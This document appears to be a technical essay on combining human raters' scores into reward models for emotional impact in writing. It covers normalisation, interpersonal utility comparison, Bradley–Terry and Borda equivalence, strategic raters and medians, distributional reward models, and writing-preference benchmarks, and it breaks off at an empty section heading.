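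If the unmoved reader had given all three eulogies a 2, they would have had no influence on the ranking, which seems right. But with an accidental difference of one point in their scores, normalisation gives them as much influence as any other reader.

Bereavement may also raise all of a reader's scores without spreading them further apart, for example to 95, 97 and 96. Subtracting that reader's mean then removes the effect of their grief as if it were lenient scoring, which matters if the other readers read different eulogies.

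### Robbins's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Economists have long argued about such comparisons, mostly because of taxes. An extra pound seems to mean less to someone who already has many, so moving money from rich to poor should raise total satisfaction. Robbins (1932) objected that this argument compares one person's satisfaction with another's, which nobody can do by observation.

The objection rests on the difference between finding out what one person prefers and comparing two people's satisfaction. If two people disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim to get more. Measuring their blood wouldn't settle it either, because that would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

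Robbins accepted that people compare satisfactions every day, and that democracies set taxes on the assumption that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction. He was happy to keep that assumption as a convenient convention, but he thought it had no scientific backing. If somebody claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as an "inferior" caste, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in *Economic Science and Political Economy*, 1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

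By this argument, z-scores are also a convention. A developer who uses them has chosen to count readers equally, and shouldn't describe the result as a measurement of how moved people were.

John Harsanyi replied in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that comparisons between people's feelings are factual claims. When two people behave alike in every observable way, he argued, we have no good reason to assume a hidden difference between their feelings. When they behave differently, we can look for causes, such as their upbringing or their bodies, and allow for them. We infer other people's feelings this way all the time, and Robbins's demand for a direct test would rule out much more than economics.

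Harsanyi's reply seems reasonable for ordinary cases, but it doesn't settle what to do about Reader 1, whose observed behaviour does differ from the others'.

A developer would have to look for the cause of Reader 1's wide spread of scores. Habit is a more likely cause if Reader 1 also spreads scores over 60 points when rating the legibility of three typefaces, and strong feeling is more likely if Reader 1 has just lost a parent.

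Robbins persuaded most economists, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Ng (1997) complains of a strong bias among modern economists and defends both measuring happiness and comparing it between people. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, argues that limits on what we can know make comparison difficult but not impossible. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model in which some comparisons between people hold and others are left undecided. That model would suit the eulogies. A developer who is confident only that Reader 1's feelings span between 25 and 60 points can rank A first, because the whole range lies above 18. If the range were 10 to 60, the developer couldn't tell which to rank first.

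### Equal influence as a rule of fairness

Z-scores can also be defended without any claim about what people feel. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) mainly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is right can put the theories' verdicts on one scale, but they treat comparing people as a problem of the same form. They propose giving every theory, or person, the same variance, which for readers' reactions means using z-scores.

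A normalisation rule could serve three purposes, and only the first requires everybody's feelings to vary equally. It could describe how strong people's preferences really are. It could be a fairness rule, adopted even though some people really do feel more, so that a "utility monster" with enormous preferences doesn't decide everything. Or it could be a way to reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about who feels more.

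Their standard is a *principle of equal say*, which they make precise in two ways. One is geometric. Treat a reader's three scores as a point in three-dimensional space. A reader who scores every text the same lies on the diagonal line through that space and has no influence on the ranking, so the distance from this line can serve as a measure of influence. For Reader 2's scores of 50, 60 and 51, with a mean of 53.7, the distance is

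√((−3.7)² + 6.3² + (−2.7)²) ≈ 7.8.

Reader 1's distance is 46.7, six times as large. For a fixed number of texts, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving every reader the same distance also gives them the same variance.

The result depends on the measure of distance. Using the largest single deviation leads to min–max instead, and using the sum of absolute deviations leads to a method based on the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that ordinary straight-line distance isn't obviously correct.

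The other argument for equalising variance draws on voting theory. Suppose we are completely uncertain about how influence will be divided among the theories, and we measure how much a tiny increase in one theory's weight improves the decision by that theory's own standard. Equalising variance is the only method that makes this improvement the same for all theories. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, the argument favours a different method.

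One argument against min–max scaling also applies to readers. Suppose one reader gives five texts 0 and five texts 100, while another gives one text 0, one text 100 and eight texts 50. Min–max scaling gives both readers the same range, but the average gap between two texts is 2.8 times as large for the first reader. Z-scores reduce this ratio to 1.2.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss the objection that some theories imply higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. It makes more sense to speak of fairness to readers, because they are people. But it is hard to see how giving little weight to the unmoved reader's one-point preference would be unfair to them.

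It is also hard to decide which texts to use when calculating the variance. Normalising separately for each decision can produce inconsistent choices, as the paper proves, and it prevents a theory from treating one decision as more important than another. The eulogies show the inconsistency. With all three included, average z-scores put B ahead of C. If we remove A and normalise again, every reader's two scores become +1 and −1, however large the gap between them was. Readers 1 and 3 prefer C, so C now beats B. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would rather normalise over all the decisions a person might face, but they admit that this is much harder. A developer would need to know how a reader feels about texts that nobody has written yet.

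A collaborator of the three is less confident. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that the search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed, and notes that no reasonable normalisation is immune to lying. Reader 3, whose favourite is C, could exploit this by lowering B's score from 68 to 60. That would cut B's average z-score from 0.35 to −0.04 and raise C's from −0.09 to 0.08. A's would rise only from −0.27 to −0.04, so C would win.

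### Whether reported happiness can be compared

Survey researchers face the same question when they compare the average happiness of two groups. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that the usual answers, such as "very happy" or "not too happy", are almost never enough to tell which group is happier, even if everyone chooses between the answers in the same way.

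Their argument relies on the weakness of ordinal scales seen with the poem and the letter, where stretching the scale reversed the order of the averages. Suppose that, on one scale that fits the answers, feelings about each eulogy follow a bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for Eulogy B, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 for Eulogy A. Now replace each feeling x by e^x, which keeps all feelings in the same order and so fits the answers equally well. The mean becomes e^(mean + variance/2), or about 4.5 for B and 16.4 for A, so A now has the higher mean.

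In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald defended numerical ratings of feelings by comparing them with what people did later. People who reported worse feelings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and to go to hospital. The relation was fairly close to a straight line, and a single rating predicted these actions better than a set of social and economic facts about the person.

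This is good evidence that reported feelings mean something, and it gives some support to treating the steps on the scale as roughly equal. It is weaker evidence about differences between individuals. Thousands of people could use the numbers very differently and their answers could still form a straight line, because many of the differences cancel out in the average. Three readers of a eulogy are far too few for their differences to cancel out this way, and reading a eulogy seldom leads to anything as easy to observe as a resignation.

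### Looking for evidence outside the scores

A reader's scores for other people's feelings can show how that reader uses the scale. An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person, whose feelings every rater scores on the same scale as their own reaction. Gary King and colleagues proposed the method for surveys in 2004. One vignette might describe Maria, who reads a letter, smiles and puts it away, and another Paul, who has to stop reading because he is crying. If Reader 1 gives Maria 30 and Paul 90, while Reader 2 gives them 50 and 60, Reader 1 appears to use six times as many points for the same difference. If both readers give Maria 40 and Paul 80, Reader 1's wide range of scores for the eulogies appears to reflect strong feeling.

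The method assumes that raters score Maria and Paul by the same standard they use for themselves, and that everyone imagines the same feelings when they read the descriptions. The second assumption brings the original problem back, because a reader who feels everything six times as strongly may imagine that Paul does too.

Developers could instead use *shared reference texts*, which they assume affect everyone equally. Two such texts are enough to correct for both a and b. With only one, the choice of text can determine whose feelings dominate. Suppose b is 0 for both readers, and Reader 1 gives a greetings card 10 and a report of a disaster 90, while Reader 2 gives them 20 and 60. Developers who assume that the card affects both readers equally would double Reader 1's scores, while those who assume this of the disaster report would cut them by a third. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe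 the same problem with two moral theories, one that values total wellbeing and one that values average wellbeing. If the theories are scaled to match for worlds with one person, the total view determines nearly every real choice about population, but if they are scaled to match for unimaginably crowded worlds, the average view does. Reference texts also fail for the bereaved reader, because a reference eulogy would affect that reader more than others, and the correction would wrongly shrink all their other scores.

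*Costly choices* require readers to give something up. Reader 1 might pay £30 to keep a copy of Eulogy A, while Reader 2 would pay £5 for Eulogy B. Payment discourages exaggeration, but it measures a feeling relative to how much the reader values money, so a rich reader may offer more for a weaker feeling. Asking readers to give up time has a similar drawback, since a retired reader has more of it to spare. Jevons called the will a pendulum whose swings show up in market prices. But by his own argument, if all of Reader 1's feelings were twice as strong, including the feelings about losing £30, Reader 1 would pay the same amount.

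Researchers can also collect clues about how strong a preference is without asking raters for anything extra. Halpern and colleagues mention one such clue, the time a rater takes to choose. Comparing raters this way requires either assuming that they read and decide at similar speeds or correcting for each rater's usual speed, which is normalisation again.

Bodily measures, such as heart rate or sweating, are harder to exaggerate than a score. But we still have to assume how a given change in the body relates to a feeling, and that this relation is the same in different people. Robbins's remark about blood tests applies if someone offers these measures as proof. Harsanyi could reply that they are ordinary evidence, which makes one explanation more likely than another.

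Several of these measures together would be more convincing than any one alone, because their assumptions fail for different reasons. If Reader 1 scored the vignettes much as others do, paid more than equally well-off readers and showed a stronger bodily reaction, the simplest explanation would be that Reader 1 was more moved. Reader 1 could instead have ordinary feelings, a more reactive body and a greater willingness to spend, but all three would have to coincide. Most reward data doesn't allow this comparison, because developers rarely have more than a score or a choice from each rater.

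### When scores tell more than rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that a developer who discards the numbers as a precaution and keeps only each rater's order can waste information, even when raters distort the scale in completely unknown ways.

In the simplest case, two texts are each randomly assigned to a different rater. Each text has one true quality, and each rater has their own rule for turning quality into a score. We know only that each rule gives better texts higher scores. Neither rater reads both texts, so there are no rankings, and a method based on rankings can do no better than chance at picking the better text.

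Always picking the text with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. If one rater is so lenient that their scores always exceed the other's, the higher score reveals only who read which text. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scored text with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and the gap is the difference between the two scores. Any other w would also do if it rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1.

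Suppose a severe rater would give the better of two eulogies 3 and the worse one 1, while a lenient rater would give them 9 and 8. Each rater scores only one eulogy. If the severe rater scores the better one, it gets 3 and the worse one gets 8. This 5-point gap favours the worse eulogy, and the method is right only 8.3% of the time. If the lenient rater scores the better one, it gets 9 and the worse one gets 1. This 8-point gap favours the better eulogy, and the method is right 94.4% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 51.4% of the time overall.

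If a deficit counts as negative, the better text's leads under the two assignments add up to (3 − 8) + (9 − 1) = 3. This sum can be rearranged as (3 − 1) + (9 − 8), where each term is the amount by which one rater prefers the better text, so both terms must be positive. Whenever one assignment favours the worse text, the other therefore favours the better text by a larger gap, and the method treats larger gaps as stronger evidence.

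The method has to be random, because Wang and Shah also prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of raters. When there are more raters and each still reads only one of the two texts, comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either, however many raters there are. Pairing up the scores, applying the random method to each pair and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to beat it. The result extends to longer lists of texts when raters score pairs of them, if every true order is equally likely beforehand.

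The guarantee makes the method less accurate when raters already use the scale in the same way. In a simulation with true qualities between 0 and 1, Wang and Shah's method reduced the error rate from 50% to about 45% when one rater added a point to every score. When both raters reported the true values, it still made the wrong choice more than a third of the time, although picking the higher score would never have failed. A developer who has good reason to think that raters use the scale similarly would do better to trust the scores. Wang and Shah also have careful reviewers in mind, and warn that crowdworkers who spend little time on each answer may give scores that don't even match their own rankings.

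For emotional impact, the most restrictive assumption is that each text has one true value, which each rater distorts differently. That may be nearly true of spelling or clarity. It would also be true of the eulogies if Readers 1, 2 and 3 had the same feelings and differed only in how they turned those feelings into scores. But an increasing rule can't change the order of anyone's scores, and these three readers put the eulogies in three different orders. Some of their disagreement must therefore be about the eulogies themselves or come from chance.

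## Combining readers who react differently

A developer can hire more raters to cancel out any mistakes behind the remaining disagreement between Readers 1, 2 and 3. But if the readers disagree because their tastes differ, hiring more raters only gives a more precise measure of the average reaction, which perhaps nobody has.

### Taste or error

Pure error has no pattern, so nobody should be able to predict it from the texts. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns in what individual readers prefer. They combined five public datasets, which together contain 1,471 stories by people and language models and judgments from 101 readers. Most of the readers were business students, and the rest were crowdworkers, creative writing students, critics and professional writers.

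The team described each story with 17 measurements, such as sentence length, ease of reading, variety of topics and how much the mood changes. They then trained a separate random forest for each reader, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each forest used the differences between two stories' measurements to predict which story its reader had scored higher. The team then calculated how heavily each forest relied on each measurement and sorted the readers into two groups by these weights.

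One group of readers valued rich but readable prose, with long sentences, deep sentence structure and a varied vocabulary. The other gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and how the emotions develop. The sorting didn't use readers' professions, but most lay readers were in the first group and most experts were in the second. The creative writing students were split between the two.

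This is suggestive, but the groups largely follow the datasets, and each dataset had its own texts and questions. In one of them, critics compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4. Mood varies far more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's (0.908 against 0.360 on the team's measure), so a forest could predict almost anyone's preference for Pron from that difference. Business students might have relied on it too if they had read the same texts. The team also added up each reader's scores for several qualities, such as creativity and readability, so the result is about judgments of quality more than feelings. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Giving critics and students the same stories would be a better test.

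Still, readers differ in their other tastes, so they probably differ in what moves them too. A developer should at least know how training handles these differences.

### What a mean hides

A reward model trained with squared error learns the mean of the ratings for each text. Suppose one eulogy gets 0 and 100 from two readers, and another gets 50 and 50. Both average 50, so they get the same reward, even though the first moved one reader deeply and the other not at all.

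Pooled choices can hide the same difference. The post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* describes a New York Times quiz in which people chose between passages by famous writers and Claude Opus 4.5's versions of them. They split 50 to 50 on an excerpt from the novel *Blood Meridian*. Most of them may have hardly cared which passage they picked, or half may have strongly disliked Claude's version and the other half the original. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two passages equal scores in either case.

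### What Bradley–Terry training computes

With more than two texts, the Bradley–Terry model follows an old voting rule called the *Borda count*, in which each reader gives a text one point for every other text they like less. Eulogy A gets 2 points, both from Reader 1. B gets 3, with 2 from Reader 2 and 1 from Reader 3. C gets 4, with 1 each from Readers 1 and 2 and 2 from Reader 3.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on many people's choices ranks texts by their Borda counts. Versions of the result are much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

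The proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of readers who choose text a over text b. Training changes the reward r(a) until a small further change no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every text a,

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all other texts b = sum of p(a, b) over all other texts b.

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for text a if it is compared once with every other text. The right side is the average number of wins it gets per reader, which is its Borda count divided by the number of readers. If one text has a higher reward than another, the model gives it a better chance against every third text and a better than even chance against the other text. It therefore has more predicted wins, so by the equation it also has a higher Borda count.

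For the eulogies, the fitted rewards are about −0.47 for A, 0 for B and +0.47 for C. The model predicts that C beats B 61.5% of the time and A 71.9% of the time, which adds up to 1.33 expected wins. Dividing C's 4 Borda points by the three readers also gives 1.33.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of texts, and a reward function that can give each text any score. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite when one text always wins, without changing the texts' order.

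### Three winners from nine scores

Each of three reasonable procedures now picks a different eulogy.

| What the developer trains on | Eulogy A | Eulogy B | Eulogy C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, squared error | 66.7 | 52.7 | 52.3 | A |
| Z-scores, squared error | −0.27 | +0.35 | −0.09 | B |
| Choices, Bradley–Terry loss | −0.47 | 0 | +0.47 | C |

The Bradley–Terry model counts Reader 1's 54-point gap between A and C as one choice, the same as Reader 2's one-point preference for C over A.

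Training on choices still has the problem of normalisation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count is equivalent to converting each reader's feeling about a text to its percentile among all that reader's feelings, then averaging the percentiles. This understates extreme feelings most, because a reader's most positive feeling gets the top percentile whether the reader was overwhelmed or mildly pleased.

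Means and Borda counts rank texts in the same order if readers' deviations from each text's average are independent from text to text and follow the same distribution for every text, though some unusual distributions are exceptions. Ordinary rating noise may come close to meeting this condition. But texts that divide readers violate it, because reactions to them vary more than reactions to other texts.

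### Broad appeal against strong support

The following example, adapted from the proofs by Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses ten readers and three invented texts to show what a Borda count favours.

| | Elegy | Letter | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six readers feel | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three readers feel | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One reader feels | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda points | 12 | 13 | 5 |

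The elegy has by far the highest mean, and six of the ten readers prefer it to each of the other texts. The letter still wins the Borda count, because nine readers prefer it to the card. If the developer removed the card, the elegy would beat the letter by 6 points to 4.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also mention the standard complaint that it rewards bland texts over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. That seems a serious drawback for a reward meant to measure emotional impact. A eulogy that deeply moves six readers in ten and doesn't affect the other four may be just what the developer wants.

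Developers often change the rule unintentionally by taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the winner alone. This ranks texts by how many of those votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The elegy then comes first with two wins.

The result also depends on which texts are compared. Suppose the developer adds two copies of Eulogy B, one with one misspelling and one with two, and every reader ranks the copies just below the original. B now has 9 Borda points and C has 8, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. This could easily happen in real data, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to texts that have many others close to them, but somebody still has to decide when two texts count as close.

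A real reward model can't set each text's score independently, because the same weights produce all its scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a model with a linear scoring function can rank one text above another even though every rater preferred the other, and say that later work extended this to richer models. Borda counts are therefore an idealised description of what training does, and real rewards may depart from them in ways that no voting rule would.

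### Majority cycles

If Reader 2 had given Eulogy C 49 instead of 51, the three eulogies would form a majority cycle. Readers 1 and 2 would prefer A to C, Readers 1 and 3 would prefer C to B, and Readers 2 and 3 would prefer B to A. Each reader's own ranking would contain no cycle, but the group would have no favourite, and the Bradley–Terry model would give all three eulogies the same reward.

One response is to assign each text a probability instead of picking a single text. In a *maximal lottery*, the probabilities are such that no other assignment would beat them by majority on average. In this cycle, each eulogy gets a probability of one third. With the original scores, C beats both others by majority, so it gets a probability of 1. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to training. It trains a policy to write texts that readers prefer to those from versions of itself,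 instead of texts that get a high score.

Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for this approach when all feelings lie between 0 and 1 and readers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the felt difference multiplied by a number η. A large η means very consistent choices. For large η, the best possible average feeling is at most about η/2 times what the lottery achieves. In the worst case, it is at least about η times what a Borda winner achieves. If each rater contributes one anonymous comparison, no method has a better worst case than the lottery.

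The lottery doesn't score how moving a text is, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to measure emotional impact. It also ignores how strongly the minority feels. With ten readers, it would assign all the probability to a text that six of them slightly preferred, even if the other four found it unbearable.

### When raters exaggerate

With Borda counts, as with z-scores, a reader can gain by misreporting. C wins if everyone is honest, but Reader 2, who likes B best, can force a three-way tie by falsely ranking C last.

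Raw means are even easier to influence. If Reader 2 gives B 100 and A 0, B's mean rises to 66 and A's falls to 50, so B wins outright. A method is *strategyproof* if no reader can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everybody else overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which gives that rater more influence over the rest.

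They also show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method (one where no rater can gain by misreporting) with k raters can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average. This follows from a result in voting theory that any strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed options. If the rule always follows one of three readers, the other two may hate everything that reader likes.

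How much this matters depends on who the raters are. People paid to read eulogies for strangers have little reason to care which one wins. Users who give a thumbs up or down in a product they rely on every day have more reason to care, and so does anyone with a political interest in what the model writes.

### The median

The median is the usual suggestion for limiting the effect of exaggerated ratings. A developer can train a reward model to predict the median by replacing the squared error with the absolute error, |r(text) − rating|, because the median minimizes the total absolute error. Reader 1 could raise their rating of Eulogy A from 90 to 100 without changing its median of 60.

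But picking the text with the highest median is not strategyproof. If every reader scores honestly, the medians are 60 for A, 60 for B and 51 for C. If Reader 3, who likes C best, instead scores both A and B at 0, A's median falls to 50 and B's to 30, so C wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median differently. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for eulogies might be warmth and detail. Their method estimates each rater's weights and a margin of error, then takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margin. They prove that this leaves raters only a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. They also prove that the policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

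The proof assumes, among other strong assumptions, that the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. A writer probably can't vary grief, warmth and sincerity that freely. The result also depends on what raters want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers raters who want the system to adopt their own answer. Under a median rule, these raters all converge on the same arbitrary answer, whatever they really think, because the system adopts only the middle answer.

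Even with honest raters, the median doesn't reflect the strong reactions of a minority. If two readers out of five give a eulogy 100 and the other three give it 0, its median is 0, and it ranks below a text that everyone gives 10.

### Protecting the least moved reader

A developer could also judge each text by its lowest score, so that no reader's bad reaction is ignored. The lowest scores are 50 for A, 30 for B and 36 for C, so A wins. After min–max normalisation, they are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, so C wins. The rule compares one reader's feeling directly with another's, so it relies heavily on those comparisons making sense.

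Multiplying the readers' scores is a compromise between using their mean and using their minimum. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers have a mean of 2, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so the first answer scores higher.

None of this works with one comparison per rater, because an evenly divided population then looks the same as an indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart, under mild conditions. Suppose each person who took the New York Times quiz had compared two similar pairs of passages. If people were indifferent, only about half of those who picked Claude's version the first time would pick it again. If they were divided into two camps, most people would choose the same way both times.

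The result should encourage developers, since asking each rater for a second comparison takes little extra work. But developers would have to record which comparisons came from the same person, and people's actual preferences may not fit the simple models that the proofs assume.

When the scores measure emotional impact, it is also unclear which readers need protecting. The reader with the lowest score may have been bored, while a reader who gave 95 may have slept badly for a week. A rule that raises the lowest score helps the bored reader but may make things worse for the distressed one.

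### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model can also predict how much readers will disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model gives each text a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a reader chooses text a over text b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given number. Another version gives a probability for each of ten possible score levels.

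Choices between texts can reveal disagreement among readers because a divisive text's win rate depends much less on how good its opponent is. For example, suppose readers' reactions to a text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It beats a weaker text (mean −1) 92% of the time and a stronger one (mean 1) 8% of the time, if both opponents also have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the first text's standard deviation is 3 instead, these figures become 63% and 37%.

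The team tested this on conversations with an AI assistant, where some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model never learned which question a label answered. To measure disagreement, the team calculated the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for the same answer. It was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels, 0.77 with only harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both, so the model did detect that the mixed labels conflicted. (For the nine raw eulogy scores, the same ratio is 0.15, although some of that spread may come from how the readers use the scale.)

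A developer can then take the spread into account when computing the reward. The team scored each answer by its 1st percentile, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33s, and tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing harm. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-level model preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when answers were scored by the mean and 13.4% when they were scored by the 1st percentile. With 1st-percentile scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

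The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is weak evidence about readers with different tastes. GPT-3.5 had relabelled half of the data, and it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. The predicted spread also includes plain inconsistency, so a wide spread doesn't prove that readers form distinct groups.

A low percentile makes sense for harmful answers, but for eulogies it would push the policy towards bland writing. A eulogy with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −1.0, while one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 1.7. A developer could instead use a high percentile, which would reward texts that a few people love. The model supplies only the distribution, so the developer has to decide whose reactions count by choosing the percentile.

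### A separate reward for each reader or group

If each reader could have their own eulogy, the developer wouldn't need to combine their reactions. Taking the raw scores at face value, the average is 66.7 if all three readers get A and 73.3 if each gets their favourite. If Reader 1 is in one group and Readers 2 and 3 are in another, the best choices are A and B, and the average is 72.7, so two rewards would be nearly as good as three.

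The common way to train group rewards is to sort raters by demographics or patterns in their choices, then train one reward model per group. Halpern and some of his coauthors have proposed a method that skips the sorting. It fits a small set of rewards so that, for each pair of texts, the share of rewards that score one text higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If three rewards rank the eulogies as the three readers do, two of them score C above A, just as two of the readers prefer C. The developer can then show several texts, let a user pick the reward that suits them, or choose a reward at random each time.

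A reward that fits one person is hard to learn because most people supply few judgments. Many methods therefore learn a few components that all readers share and estimate only how much each reader cares about each one. If the components were warmth, humour and detail, a new reader would need only three weights, which a handful of comparisons might roughly determine. These weights can change which text ranks first, unlike the separate lines that Raj fitted for each rater.

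This needs data that link many choices to the same person. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a preference dataset for personalising creative writing. Models trained on such data may still not learn what moves a given reader, for the reasons that apply to any single score.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalising a reward for emotional impact raises another worry, because a reward that fits one person closely also describes what will affect that person most. A group's reward can also be wrong about individual members. A critic whom the system has grouped with "experts" might be moved by the kind of plain letter that the group's reward scores low.

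### The case for one average

The driver's daughter, his colleagues and a neighbour would usually all hear the same eulogy, so somebody has to decide how much each person's reaction counts. Keeping separate rewards only postpones that decision. A policy that writes for strangers has a similar problem, because the reward that applies to them is unknown.

Averages also need less data than estimates of the spread or of separate groups' reactions. With three ratings per text, a mean is rough, but those other estimates are much rougher, and a developer who uses them may end up training on chance differences in which readers rated which texts.

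A mean of ratings can also take account of a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poor students. If the chatbot learns from users' choices, it stops mentioning the grants, which slightly benefits the majority and badly harms the applicants who need the money. If it learned from the mean of how much each user gains, it would keep the grants in its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that this sensitivity to strong reactions is dangerous if the people who have them want something harmful. It also gives the most weight to whoever exaggerates most.

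The mean rating seems a reasonable default for texts that many people will read, provided the developer has reason to think raters use the scale in similar ways. It is a poor choice when a text is for one known reader, or when ratings regularly split into high and low clusters. To check for such splits, the developer has to store each rating with a label identifying the rater.

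## How much of the reaction the reward model and the policy use

Once a developer chooses how to combine readers' scores, the reward model has to predict the combined score for texts that nobody has rated. If it can't, the choice between raw means and z-scores hardly matters.

### What existing reward models know about taste

Common tests of reward models include many pairs in which one answer is unsafe or factually wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test built from pairs in which neither text has such faults. It contains 1,800 pairs (1,200 English and 600 Chinese) from 51 categories of writing, including eulogies. Language models wrote the texts, a filter removed those with errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative).

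The team then tested four scalar reward models, which output only a number, and three that write out their reasoning before they judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the text that annotators preferred.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | no | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | no | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | no | 53.1 | 52.0 |
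| RM-Mistral-7B | no | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The scalar models average 52.7%, barely better than guessing, while the best reasoning model reaches 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that predicting such preferences may require explicit reasoning.

The table only weakly supports that. The other two reasoning models did much worse than the best one, and in English the better of them only tied with a scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error. If so, at least one of the eight figures behind the 52.7% average is wrong. AceMath was also an odd choice, because its developers built it to judge mathematics.

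The paper also stresses how much each model's accuracy varies by genre, with AceMath falling to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the category probably had only 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right.

The pairs are also loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the two texts in every pair were about equally long.

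Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. At least two annotators always agree when all three have a preference, so a pair like Eulogies A and B could meet the first condition. If the pair were kept, the benchmark would treat B as the right answer because Readers 2 and 3 prefer it, and would count a correct prediction of Reader 1's preference as a mistake. High accuracy on the benchmark therefore means that a model predicts what most annotators prefer.

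Newer general-purpose models haven't done much better as judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, GLM-5.1 59.1%, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B 63.9% when it reasoned first. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57.2% but didn't help GLM-5.1 or Qwen3-32B.

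### What they can learn from examples

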